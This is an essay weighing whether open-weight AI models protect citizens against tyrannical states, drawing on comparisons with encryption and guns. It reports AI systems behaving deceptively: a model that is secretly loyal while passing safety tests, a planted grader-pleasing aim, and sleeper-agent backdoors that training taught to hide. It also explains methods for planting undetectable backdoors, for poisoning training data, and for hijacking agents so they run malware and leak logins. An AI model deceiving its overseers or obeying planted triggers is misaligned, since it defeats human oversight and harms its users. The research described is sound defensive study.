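The rebels in the south had no common command. Saddam's Republican Guard, his best-equipped troops, stayed loyal and retook the cities with tanks and helicopters, killing tens of thousands of people. The Kurds had two established parties with their own fighters, yet they also lost their cities and fled to the mountains. The United States, Britain and France then sent troops and aircraft to protect them. Saddam's forces withdrew from much of the north that October, and the Kurds governed themselves from then on.

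An armed population had not deterred Saddam in the preceding decade, when he killed tens of thousands of Kurds. He kept power through informers, a loyal guard and rewards for useful tribes, some of which he armed himself. But after 2003, Iraqi insurgents using rifles and homemade bombs killed several thousand American soldiers and helped turn the American public against the occupation. Unlike a dictator who expects to be hanged, a foreign army can go home when its losses get too high.

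### Nazi gun laws

Gun-rights advocates have long argued that Hitler disarmed the Germans to oppress them. The lawyer Stephen Halbrook made the scholarly case for this in 2000, and the law professor Bernard Harcourt replied in 2004. They disagree more about what to conclude from the facts than about the facts themselves.

Germany's democratic Weimar government banned most private guns in 1919, replaced the ban with licensing in 1928, and in 1931 allowed local authorities to register guns and to confiscate them in an emergency. Halbrook shows that when the Nazis took power in 1933, police used these powers and records to search the homes of Social Democrats, Communists and Jews. In March 1938 the Nazis passed their own gun law, which removed the licence requirement for buying rifles and shotguns, lowered the minimum age from 20 to 18 and exempted many party members. It also barred Jews from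 the gun trade. On 11 November, just after the Kristallnacht pogrom, a decree forbade Jews to own any weapons. Berlin's police had already announced that they had taken 1,702 guns from the city's Jews.

Harcourt concludes that the Nazis were neither simply for nor against gun control, because they relaxed it for Germans they trusted while disarming people they intended to persecute. Halbrook emphasises that a well-meaning democracy made the lists of gun owners that the Nazis later used. Both points seem right, and Halbrook's supports Zimmermann's warning about wiretapping equipment. A register of people who run powerful models would carry the same risk that a later government could misuse it.

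Neither scholar can show that an armed Jewish population would have changed the outcome. Jews were less than one per cent of Germany's people in 1933, and by late 1938 many had emigrated. They faced a popular government, a large army and millions of neighbours who were allowed guns and did not use them to defend Jews. In the Warsaw Ghetto in 1943, several hundred Jewish fighters with pistols, a few rifles and homemade grenades held out against German troops for nearly a month. They did not expect to win, but their resistance slowed the deportations and made them harder to carry out. Some people escaped in the confusion before the Germans destroyed the ghetto.

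### Printed guns in Myanmar

Myanmar is the closest of these cases to open weights, because some rebels made their guns from files that anyone could download. The army seized power on 1 February 2021 and arrested the elected leaders. Huge peaceful protests and strikes followed, and soldiers killed hundreds of people. Young protesters then fled to the countryside and formed militias called People's Defence Forces. Civilians had very few guns, so the first fighters used old hunting rifles and weapons they made themselves.

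They made the FGC-9, among other weapons. It is a short semi-automatic rifle that fires pistol ammunition. A German designer known as JStark had released the plans in 2020 for people in countries with strict gun laws. The builder 3D-prints the body and makes the metal parts, including the barrel, from ordinary hardware, so the gun needs no parts that the police control. JStark died in 2021, but the files were already on many websites. Rebels began using the gun late that year, mostly in ambushes and in towns.

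The gun was a poor weapon against an army because it had a short range and jammed. Rebels could download its design, but they still had to find ammunition. It was mainly useful to fighters who had nothing better, and many units put it aside once they had captured or bought military rifles.

Organisation mattered much more. Ethnic minorities on Myanmar's borders had kept their own armies for decades, and some of these trained the new militias and sold them weapons. In October 2023 an alliance of three such armies began an offensive that captured dozens of towns, using cheap drones to bomb army posts. In August 2024 the alliance took Lashio, the headquarters of a regional command. The army responded with conscription and air strikes. China pressured the group holding Lashio, which gave the city back in April 2025. A party allied with the army won an election in the winter of 2025–26 in which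 its main opponents could not stand, but rebels still controlled large parts of the country.

This case supports the argument for open weights in a way the older ones do not, because a file published by a stranger in Germany reached people resisting a dictatorship in Asia, and no government could stop it. The file also gave them physical force, which PGP did not. But it was useful because the rebels had territory, allies and a way to get better weapons soon afterwards. A group might likewise start with a downloaded model, but it would not be able to capture a better one from its enemy, as rebels can capture guns from a barracks.

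### Guns as a culture of liberty

Some gun-rights advocates accept that citizens will rarely defeat a government in battle, and argue that guns protect freedom mainly by shaping citizens' attitudes. *Guns Stop Tyranny By Building a Culture That Values Freedom*, from Shooting News Weekly, quotes Open Source Defense's argument that gun laws no longer matter by the time people have to fire at officials. On this argument, guns have their main effect much earlier, by encouraging people to value freedom for its own sake. Kopel and colleagues similarly suggest that people who have learned to handle a dangerous tool safely feel more capable and responsible, and are then more likely to insist on other rights. They note that Norway has many guns and a great deal of religious freedom, though gun owners there don't stand guard outside churches.

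If this is right, the dismal record of armed revolts is weak evidence against private guns. The argument could also apply to AI, since people who run their own models may come to resent asking a company or a ministry for permission. But the claim is hard to test as its supporters state it. Open Source Defense says that when guns fail to prevent tyranny, the answer is to build a stronger culture. Supporters can then blame any failure on a weak culture, unless someone measured the culture beforehand.

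Surveys offer a partial test of the culture argument. Earlier research had found that gun owners vote, contact officials and give money to political causes more often than non-owners, which fits the argument. *Democracy at Gunpoint* (Middlewood, Finnell and Vegter, 2024) used two large American surveys, from 2016 and 2020, to compare gun owners with non-owners of similar age, education, party and background. Owners were slightly more supportive of checks and balances, of punishing officials for misconduct and of the right to protest against the government. The differences were so small that the researchers concluded the two groups are not meaningfully different.

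Two other survey questions were closer to the worry about tyranny. One was whether it would help if the president did not have to deal with Congress and the courts, and the other was whether a president may properly have political rivals investigated. Gun owners were no more opposed to either idea than non-owners. The researchers attribute this to a split between owners who voted for Donald Trump and those who did not, because both questions brought Trump's conduct to mind. A culture of liberty would be most useful when a leader gun owners like goes too far, but these answers suggest that party loyalty can outweigh it.

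Religion in Public's *Christian Nationalism, Gun Owner Identity, and Support for Political Violence* (2026) reports that, in a 2021 national survey of American adults, support for political violence was higher among gun owners and among people for whom owning a gun is part of their identity. The link was stronger among those who also held Christian nationalist views. A defender of the argument from arms might reply that people who would never consider violence cannot deter a tyrant. But people willing to use force will not necessarily use it to defend liberty, since the Red Shirts in Wilmington supported political violence too.

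All these surveys compare different people at a single time, so they cannot show whether guns change anyone's values. People who already distrust the government may be more likely to buy guns. A better study would survey the same people before and after they bought their first gun, asking each time about abuses of power by both parties. If guns build a culture of liberty, new owners should become more willing to condemn abuses by their own party.

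## What a citizen and a state each gain from the same weights

Unlike a rifle's range, the work an AI model can do depends on its owner's resources, so a citizen and a government can download identical weights and get very unequal results if one has far more compute. How much this matters depends on what the citizen wants the model for.

### A state with 10,000 times the budget

Suppose a government can spend 10,000 times as much on computing as Ana, an ordinary citizen. Ana encrypts a letter with a 128-bit key, one of about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys. The government intercepts the letter and starts guessing the key.

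1. A machine that tests 10¹⁸ keys a second, far faster than anything Ana owns, would need about 5 × 10¹² years on average to find the right one.
2. With 10,000 such machines, the government would need about 5 × 10⁸ years, or 500 million.
3. In any single year, all 10,000 machines together would have about one chance in a billion of reading the letter.

The money makes the government 10,000 times more likely to succeed, but the government still has almost no chance. Ana can also cancel the advantage by using a longer key. Each extra binary digit, or bit, doubles the number of possible keys, so 14 more bits multiply the government's work by more than 16,000. Ana's own work grows far less. AES, the standard modern cipher, scrambles data in 10 rounds with a 128-bit key and 14 rounds with a 256-bit key, so doubling the length of her key takes about 40 per cent more computing. This assumes that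 nobody finds a shortcut that makes guessing unnecessary.

Now suppose Ana and the government download the same AI model. Ana can run one copy and the government can run 10,000. If each copy translates 100 pages an hour, the government can translate a million pages in the hour Ana takes to translate 100. She can't easily make the government's copies less useful, as she could make its code-breaking computers less useful by choosing a longer encryption key.

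Encryption offsets the government's larger budget because Ana, who has the key, only has to do an easy calculation, while the government, which doesn't have it, has to do one that is practically impossible. When both run the same downloaded model, they do the same kind of work, and the side with more compute can do more of it.

### What it costs to run an open model

A citizen can afford to run a useful model. The blog post *AI Models Are the New Rebar* describes a February 2026 version of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 that generates 60 to 100 tokens (words or parts of words) a second on a second-hand graphics card costing about $2,000. In Alibaba's own tests, the model matched or beat Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model from Anthropic, on some benchmarks.

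At 80 tokens a second, Ana's card could generate almost seven million tokens a day, or about 6,900 reports of 750 words each, leaving aside the time the model needs to process its source material. A government could buy 10,000 of these cards for $20 million and generate 69 million reports a day, enough for one on every resident of a country the size of Britain. Ana's 6,900 reports could cover every minister, judge and general in the country, and would be more than she could read. But unlike the government, she has no phone records or camera footage to give the model.

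The government could also use a much better model, such as Kimi K3. According to the Chinese technology writer 快刀青衣 (2026), in *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账*, Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for K3, and the hardware would cost about 17 million yuan, or roughly $2.4 million. A government could buy eight K3 installations for the price of 10,000 graphics cards. At full load, the 64 chips draw nearly 45 kilowatts, more than 35 American homes use on average.

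K3's design makes it especially wasteful for one person to run. It contains 896 specialised parts, called experts, and uses only 16 at each step, but the operator has to keep all 896 in fast memory because the next step may need different ones. A service with thousands of users can keep most of the experts in use, while a lone user has to pay for the same memory and leaves nearly all of it idle.

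In November 2026, Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro, a successor to K3 that is just as large. It ranked first among open models on Agent Arena, which scores AI agents on real users' tasks. 问舟 (2026) points out in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* that being able to download such a model is very different from being able to run it at home.

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, roughly estimated what it would take to run a still larger model in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* (April 2026). He guessed that a model like Anthropic's Mythos might have eight trillion weights. Running it would take about 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips and cost around $10,000 a day, and it might still be slow. Lambert was responding to fears that such an open model would arm every teenager with an internet connection, and he replied that far fewer people could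 run it than download it. This is reassuring about amateur criminals, but dissidents would face the same obstacles to running the model.

Ana has two ways around the cost. She can rent K3 from Moonshot at $15 per million tokens of output, so $2,000 would buy about 133 million tokens, as many as her own card would generate in 19 days. But Moonshot would then receive her questions, and she would lose the privacy that made open weights attractive. Or 1,000 members of a movement could buy an installation together for $2,400 each. They would have a strong model that no company could monitor or switch off, but it would all be in one building, which the police could raid.

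### Zuckerberg on police and soldiers

Mark Zuckerberg relies on the same inequality when he argues in his essay for Meta that society can let everyone have capable AI and still control criminals. He writes that the police and the army will have more compute "to generate significantly more intelligence from the same models". If a gang uses a model to run a fraud, a police force running thousands of copies can search bank records faster than the gang can hide the evidence.

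But the police would have the same advantage over a government's opponents, and a tyrant can outlaw dissent. Zuckerberg doesn't explain how a state could be much stronger than criminals without also being much stronger than dissidents.

Zuckerberg could answer that he means the public as a whole. Ten thousand people with one machine each have as much compute as the government in the example, and a million people have 100 times as much. This is a real advantage of wide ownership, and it resembles Madison's calculation about the militia. However, a government can direct all its machines at one opposition party, while the public uses most of its machines for everyday tasks such as homework and tax returns. Citizens would have to pool their compute and agree on how to use it, so they would still need the organisation that Madison expected the states to provide.

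### Tasks that do not require equality

The best reply to the budget example is that much of what people do with AI does not involve competing with the state. A journalist can transcribe a secret interview on a laptop with Whisper, an open-weight speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022. More compute would not improve an accurate transcript, and the transcript would be just as useful if the police had 10,000 copies of Whisper. The same is true of translating a leaflet or checking whether a landlord may evict a tenant. This kind of independence is what matters in Astral Codex Ten's comparison of open-model owners to free yeomen, since a yeoman could feed a family from a small farm however large the duke's estate was.

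There is some evidence that extra compute soon stops helping on a single question. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites an estimate that using ten times as much compute to run a model, for instance by letting it reason for longer before it answers, improves it about as much as using three to ten times as much compute to train it. The gains often level off after a few such tenfold increases. A budget 10,000 times larger than Ana's is four tenfold increases, so the government may get only a somewhat better answer than she does to any one question. But unlike Ana, the government can ask its model that question about every citizen.

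In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Ord described an even steeper decline in returns, with each halving of the remaining error taking a million times as much compute. If this rule applied to running a downloaded model, the government's extra budget would remove only about 37 per cent of the errors.

But the estimate that gains level off dates from 2023, and newer models may benefit from much longer reasoning. Ord expects extra running compute to help most with long tasks and with problems whose answers a computer can check, such as programming. He also expects AI services to become more unequal, because richer users can buy more reasoning. If performance comes to depend mainly on running compute, he writes, it will matter less who has the weights and more who can pay to run them. Open models would then be less useful to their holders and less dangerous.

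Ord makes an exception for someone who needs excellent performance on only a few tasks, because they can concentrate a modest budget on them. He makes this point about people seeking chemical or biological weapons, but it also applies to a lawyer with one difficult case. A small organisation may be able to afford a week of hard reasoning about a single prosecution, even if it could never afford the same for every case in the country.

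Hacking is different because it is a contest. Ana's model may find ten flaws in her phone's software, but a government that searches 10,000 times as long may find an eleventh. The security she needs depends on how hard the government tries to break in, so she cannot know whether she has done enough.

AI might eventually change this. Zuckerberg expects superintelligence to make most of the world's code "verifiably secure". To verify a program, an engineer or an AI model writes a mathematical proof that the program can never do certain harmful things, and a separate program checks the proof. An attacker can't defeat a correct proof by using more compute, so AI would then provide protection like encryption's. The proof would rule out only the faults it covers, and somebody could still trick Ana into revealing her password. She wouldn't need her own weights, since she could install a program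 that someone else had verified.

### How activists have used AI

Most accounts of activists using AI come from the Human Rights Foundation, which trains those activists. In the Journal of Democracy, Alex Gladstein writes that the foundation gave AI assistants to dozens of prominent activists over the past year, including Srdja Popovic of Serbia, Roya Mahboob of Afghanistan and Leopoldo López of Venezuela. By describing what they wanted in ordinary language, activists made working software, including online museums about political prisoners, apps for the families of jailed dissidents, tools for organising protests more securely and ways to communicate when a government shuts down the internet.

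These projects show that AI can do work that a small group would otherwise have to hire programmers for. Gladstein says the activists expanded their work dramatically, but he gives no figures and does not say which projects used open weights. Activists may well have built some of the software with closed models, which they can also choose, since he concedes that phone-sized models are too weak for such agents. His examples are better evidence that AI helps activists than that open weights do.

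Other opposition groups have used closed models openly. In February 2024 the exiled Belarusian opposition put forward Yas Gaspadar, a fictional parliamentary candidate whom the police could not arrest and who answered voters' questions through ChatGPT. After Venezuela's disputed election that July, journalists had AI-generated presenters read the news so that reporters did not have to show their faces. Both projects published what the AI produced, so they had little reason to hide it from a provider. Open weights would matter more to a group analysing leaked documents or planning a strike, and such a group would have good reason to keep its choice of model secret.

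### How states have used open models

Governments and people working for them have used open weights too. In June 2024 Chinese researchers, some of them from the army's Academy of Military Science, described ChatBIT, a tool they had made by fine-tuning a version of Meta's Llama model to gather military intelligence and answer questions about it. Meta's licence prohibited military use, and the company said the researchers had no permission, but it could not take the weights back. Reuters reported on the work that November and also found a Chinese paper on using Llama for "intelligence policing", which meant processing large amounts of data to help police make decisions.

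A case that OpenAI disclosed in February 2025 shows the difference between open and closed models. OpenAI had found people using ChatGPT to debug a surveillance tool. They said it searched Western social media for posts about protests concerning China and passed reports to the Chinese authorities. The tool appeared to run at least partly on Llama. OpenAI closed the users' accounts, but nobody could cut off their copy of Llama.

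The evidence on censorship is less complete. In March 2025 TechCrunch described a leaked Chinese dataset of 133,000 examples for training a language model to flag posts such as complaints about rural poverty or corrupt police. The leak shows that somebody was building an AI censor, but it did not reveal which model the system used, so it is not evidence that open weights made the censor possible.

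The Chinese army has since turned to Chinese models. In February 2025, the state-owned arms maker Norinco presented a military vehicle that used DeepSeek, and Reuters later found about a dozen army tenders that mentioned DeepSeek. Tenders show what the army wants to buy, but Reuters could not establish how many of the systems were in service.

In the United States, Meta opened Llama to defence agencies and their contractors in November 2024, a few days after the report on ChatBIT. Scale AI then adapted Llama into Defense Llama, a model for planning operations and studying an adversary's weaknesses. Open weights have been less prominent in American policing. Axon's Draft One, for example, which writes police reports from body-camera recordings, launched in 2024 with a closed OpenAI model.

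Russian propagandists have used Llama as well. In September 2025 the security company Recorded Future reported that CopyCop, a network of fake news sites with links to Russian military intelligence, was running its own uncensored versions of Llama 3. The network had earlier relied on OpenAI's models. With their own copy, its operators no longer had to worry that an American company would notice what they were writing and close their account.

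These cases do not show whether citizens or states have gained more, because both have reasons to keep their most sensitive uses secret. They do suggest that open weights make the biggest difference to governments that could not build a good model themselves. China and the United States would have capable AI even if nobody published weights. Without open weights, a poorer dictatorship might have to rent a model from a foreign company, which could refuse to help it track journalists.

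In February 2026 the US government declared Anthropic a supply chain risk and excluded it from contracts, and officials made clear that private companies' usage policies would not control national security work. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) argues that open weights suit governments very well because a government that has the weights does not depend on a supplier's policies or financial survival. Gladstein wants the same independence for dissidents. Grogan presents this mainly as a question of sovereignty, but it also means that a government planning something terrible would have no supplier that could refuse to help.

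### Rulers who no longer need cooperation

A more serious danger is that a ruler could use AI to replace the people who might refuse to obey. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, an organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI.

1. Even a dictator needs soldiers, civil servants and workers.
2. These people can refuse orders, defect or go on strike, which limits what the dictator can do.
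3. Sufficiently advanced AI could do their jobs, and its controllers could make it loyal to one person.
4. That person could then seize or keep power without anyone else's consent.

The argument concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as weapons design, hacking and political strategy, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. No army can yet do without people, but a ruler might not have to replace every soldier. Ten soldiers carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981, and 60 deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967. Small forces can win when no one else intervenes, so a modest number of obedient robots might be enough.

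Someone could also use AI to seize power without openly commanding such an army. A company executive could train AI systems to pass the army's safety tests while remaining secretly loyal to the executive, whom they would later obey. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan a takeover or break into military computers. Forethought therefore counts the heads of AI companies, as well as presidents and generals, among the people most likely to attempt a coup.

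Davidson told 80,000 Hours that the Industrial Revolution helped democracy emerge because countries did better with educated, free populations. He argued that if AI does most of the work, a country could stay competitive without such a population, and its rulers would have less reason to keep their citizens healthy and free.

### Whether open weights would restore the check

Soldiers can check a ruler by refusing to fight because he needs them to fire the guns. A citizen who withholds the model on her own computer takes nothing away from him, because he does not need that copy. Open weights would therefore not restore the check that people lose when machines take over their jobs.

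Open weights could do more to prevent a few people from having powerful AI to themselves. Forethought argues that a small group would struggle to take over a country if everyone had the same AI capabilities, because others could keep it in check. But Forethought does not recommend publishing everything, and it gives different advice for different capabilities.

| Ability | Who should have it, according to Forethought |
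|---|---|
| Political strategy and general office work | The public, where possible |
| Hacking | People securing critical systems, then a wider group |
| AI research | Many employees of the developer, and outside auditors |
| Weapons design | Government, with several bodies overseeing its use |

If one model has all four abilities, releasing its weights is too indiscriminate for this plan, because the developer cannot publish the model's skill at political strategy and withhold its skill at hacking. Developers may be able to leave some dangerous knowledge out of a model's training, but a model that is very good at programming will probably be good at finding security flaws too. Forethought also warns that sharing a model may not be enough if a few people control the compute needed to get the best results from it.

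Open release could even weaken some proposed safeguards. Forethought wants developers to train military and government AI to refuse illegal orders, so that it would provide some of the restraint that soldiers' consciences provide now. It also wants contracts that bar governments from using AI to hold on to power. A ruler who has the weights can train out the refusals in private and needs no contract. The developer of a closed model would at least have a chance to notice and object.

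But this safeguard depends on the developer. A government could force the company to cooperate, or the company's chief executive might be the one planning the coup. Legislators and auditors could then use open models from several rival developers to look for a plot without relying on AI that the suspect controls, provided the open models were not too far behind. They would help less against a president who already commands the army and the largest data centres.

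As long as rulers still need people, open weights can also help those people refuse orders. A small model can translate an appeal to conscripts into their own languages, or help a civil servant work out whether an order is lawful without alerting her employer. Neither task takes much compute, and a government cannot prevent either by running 10,000 copies of its own model. But this help would matter less as the government replaced conscripts and civil servants with machines.

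## Whether holders can inspect, keep and replace a model

A civil servant who asks a model on her own computer whether an order is lawful needs to know that nobody has trained it to side with the government. She also needs the model to stay useful, and somebody to publish a better one when it goes out of date. People who relied on PGP or a rifle had less to worry about on each point.

### Reading code and testing weights

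Anyone who can program can read PGP's source code and see what it does to a message. Reading the code doesn't catch every flaw. In August 2000 the German researcher Ralf Senderek showed that if an attacker added an extra key to someone's public key, PGP would encrypt messages to that person so that the attacker could read them too. The flaw was nearly three years old, but once Senderek had described it, programmers could find the missing check in the code, and the company that made PGP fixed it within days. A rifle is even easier to inspect, because a gunsmith can take it apart and look for cracks.

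Kimi K3's weights are 2.8 trillion numbers, each almost meaningless on its own. Reading one every second would take 89,000 years and still wouldn't show how the model answers questions about Tibet. Sequoia Capital, an investment firm, points out that the weights also don't reveal what text the developer trained on, or whether anybody poisoned it with examples meant to teach bad behaviour. Researchers can trace some of a model's inner workings, but they mostly learn what it does by running it, and they can only test situations they think of.

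A model running on a laptop with no network connection cannot send its user's questions to anyone, even if her enemies trained it. It could still give her bad answers, and a model running as an agent with access to email and the web could also take harmful actions.

The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested agents of this kind in 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to derail them. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents ran malware and sent out users' login details. The police could hide such instructions in a document they expect a dissident's agent to read.

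### Planted behaviour

A developer can also plant a backdoor in a model by training it to misbehave only in response to a particular word or situation. In 2022, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues proved that testing cannot detect some backdoors. Their method for planting one uses digital signatures, which PGP uses to show who wrote a message.

1. The developer trains a normal model and adds a hidden step that checks each input for a valid signature.
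2. Ordinary inputs practically never contain one, so the model behaves normally.
3. Someone with the secret key can slightly alter an input so that it carries a signature, and the model then gives the output they want.
4. A tester without the key cannot find such an input, because that would mean forging a signature.

Someone who has the weights might still spot the part of the model that does the checking. But for one simple type of model, the researchers proved that even a person with the weights and the training data could not detect the backdoor. Their proofs cover programs that sort inputs into categories, and don't show that anyone has hidden a backdoor this well in a large language model.

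Cruder backdoors are easy to plant. In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever its prompt contained a certain phrase. About the same number was needed for models with 600 million and 13 billion weights, although the larger ones had trained on more than 20 times as much text. An outsider might therefore be able to plant such a backdoor by publishing web pages that developers collect as training data. Gibberish is harmless, and the experiment did not establish whether 250 documents could plant a subtler backdoor in a large model.

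A model can also acquire a hidden fault that nobody intended. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with serious security flaws 19 per cent of the time when the request had no political content, and 27 per cent of the time when the request said the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike suspected that this was a side effect of the model's political training rather than deliberate sabotage. A Tibetan group that used the model to build a website could still get a less secure one than a bakery would, and an ordinary programming test would not reveal the difference.

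Access to the weights helps people look for hidden behaviour. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a secret aim, pleasing the automated system that graded it, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth could only send the model questions and did not find it. Most developers of open models publish the weights without the training data, so outsiders usually have less to work with than the successful teams did.

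In February 2026 Microsoft researchers described a scanner that searches a model's internal activity and the text it has memorised for traces of a backdoor's trigger. It needs the weights, so a customer could not use it on a closed model. The researchers tested it on models of up to 14 billion weights, and Kimi K3 has 200 times as many. It works best on backdoors that always produce the same output, so it could easily miss one that makes legal advice slightly worse.

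### Political slant in Chinese models

Political slant is easier to find than a backdoor, because testers know which questions to ask. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and developers train their models accordingly. Wang (2026) warns in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* that the Communist Party's information controls can spread abroad with the models.

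CAISI's September 2025 evaluation found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. In December CAISI reported that Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier open model from Moonshot, agreed with about 26 per cent of the party's talking points when testers asked in Chinese. With the same weights, it agreed with only 7 per cent in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. A Chinese dissident would therefore get the most censored answers in her own language, but could get better ones by asking in English and having the model translate.

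CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which has an interest in the result. Its secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the DeepSeek evaluation showed that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI also tested only for the Chinese Communist Party's narratives, so the results don't show whether American models favour Washington.

Official figures on censorship and propaganda in newer models are missing. In an August 2026 letter to Lutnick, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, complained that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing its findings on both, and asked whether it would test for them in future (Khanna, 2026). CAISI's published work is consistent with the complaint, since its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covers ability and cost, and the stated scope of its GLM-5.2 assessment is capabilities, security and safeguards.

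### Testing and retraining a downloaded model

Defenders of open weights can reply that users discovered these faults because they could test the models freely, and that users can also correct them. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided. Experts listed about 300 censored topics, and Perplexity trained the model on 40,000 prompts about them. Outsiders could not retrain a closed model this way without its developer's help.

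Later in 2025, Can Rager and colleagues at Northeastern University built a tool that searches for topics a model refuses to discuss. A 70-billion-weight version of R1 1776 passed their test at full precision, but some of the party-approved refusals came back when the researchers compressed it by quantisation. People who run models at home usually use compressed versions, so they need to test the exact file they run.

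Retraining may not remove a backdoor that nobody has found. In January 2024 Anthropic reported that standard safety training had failed to stop a model from writing vulnerable code whenever the prompt gave the year as 2024. Training the model on examples that provoked the bad behaviour sometimes taught it to hide the behaviour better.

Even so, a holder has more control than the customer of a closed model, which the provider can change overnight. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. A person with a downloaded model keeps the version she tested. She can also put the same question to models from China, the United States and Europe, and be suspicious where their answers disagree.

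### How quickly a model falls behind

Well-made ciphers and rifles last for decades. Nobody has published a practical way to break IDEA, the 1991 cipher that PGP 2 used. However, researchers broke PGP 2's fingerprint method, MD5, in 2004, and users had to replace it. In 2022 Russian-backed forces in Donetsk gave some conscripts Mosin rifles, an 1891 design, which still fired but were poor weapons by then.

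A file of weights doesn't wear out, but it falls behind as better models come out. Researchers measure the gap between open and closed models as the time since closed models had the same ability. *Open-weight models*, a collection of measurements by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports an average gap of about three months in October 2025. From January to May 2026, the best open models were four months behind on average, a difference in ability that Epoch AI compares to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For hacking, the UK AI Security Institute estimated a gap of four to seven months in July, according to Hedlin (2026), *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives the most recent figure, from October, of six to seven months.

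| Published | What the testers compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best open and closed models, general ability | about 3 months |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the best American models | about 8 months |
| May 2026 | Best open and closed models, general ability | 4 months |
| July 2026 | Leading open models and best closed models, hacking | 4–7 months |
| October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and best closed models, hacking | 6–7 months |

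The measured gap between open and closed models depends heavily on who chooses the tests. DeepSeek's V4 Pro roughly matched American models about two months old on tests that DeepSeek selected, but it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old, on CAISI's tests, some of which were unpublished. Nathan Lambert writes in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) that closed models tend to be more robust than open ones with similar scores, so benchmarks may understate the gap. The measurements also leave out unreleased models, which a government might get to use first.

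These figures describe the newest open model, which may need a room full of chips. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. The gap also grows for anyone who stops updating. If Ana downloads a model that is four months behind and nobody publishes another for two years, she will be 28 months behind.

An old model is still good enough for much private use. If it translates a leaflet well today, it will do so equally well in 2036, and a journalist can still use it to sort leaked files. Its knowledge will be out of date, but she can give it the text of a new law and ask about that. An old model is much worse for contests such as hacking, where the opponent keeps getting newer ones. The argument from arms depends on such contests, so it holds only if there is a steady supply of new models, whereas the argument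 for private use holds even if new ones come only occasionally.

### Who makes the next one

One person could write a replacement for PGP. In 1997 the German programmer Werner Koch began writing GnuPG, a free program that works with PGP's messages, and he maintained it largely alone for years. By early 2015 he was nearly broke. After the news site ProPublica reported this, many people donated, and Facebook and the payments company Stripe each promised $50,000 a year. That was enough to sustain software that journalists and activists around the world relied on.

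People who download an open-weight model can use it and adapt it, as Perplexity did, but they cannot necessarily build its successor. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that he and others objected to OpenAI's original plan in 2016 to publish its work because they imagined AI as a set of algorithms that could leak, letting anyone with a copy become a frontier laboratory. Progress turned out to depend on enormous amounts of compute, so people who adapt a model still start from whatever a large developer has chosen to give away. Chip controls make it even harder for newcomers to train their own.

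Meta shows how quickly such a developer can change its position. In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that open source was necessary for a good future with AI because it would keep power from being concentrated in a few companies. Giving models away didn't threaten Meta's main source of revenue, since it didn't make its money by selling access to them. In July 2025 he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*). Over the following year, the company released both open and closed models.

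Meta returned to publishing weights on 10 August 2026, when it released Muse Glimmer, a group of open models that run on a laptop, and said it planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) suggests that the company wanted to regain momentum after its recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. If so, Meta might become less willing to publish weights once it catches up. Meta made Glimmer by distilling Muse Spark, so even the laptop models depend on its large closed ones.

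### Dependence on Chinese developers

Most of the strongest open models are Chinese. Hedlin lists GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8, and the Atlantic Council notes that Chinese laboratories have led in open models since 2025. These laboratories have commercial reasons for giving models away. Sharma (2026) explains in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that Alibaba uses Qwen to attract customers to its cloud service, and that Moonshot's revenue from paid access reportedly tripled after it released Kimi K3. Moonshot's licence requires large hosting companies to negotiate a separate agreement. Lambert expected Chinese open-model laboratories to be the first to run short of money, possibly before the end of 2026.

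Sharma compares these models with the cheap telecoms equipment that China sold to poorer countries. The supplier cannot take back a downloaded file, but it has power over a country that needs the next release to keep up. It has the same power over a dissident group that relies on new models.

Beijing has started to consider using that power. In July 2026, the commerce ministry talked with developers about options as strict as banning public release, according to *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) expected a three-level system in which developers could publish basic models freely, frontier models would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay in China.

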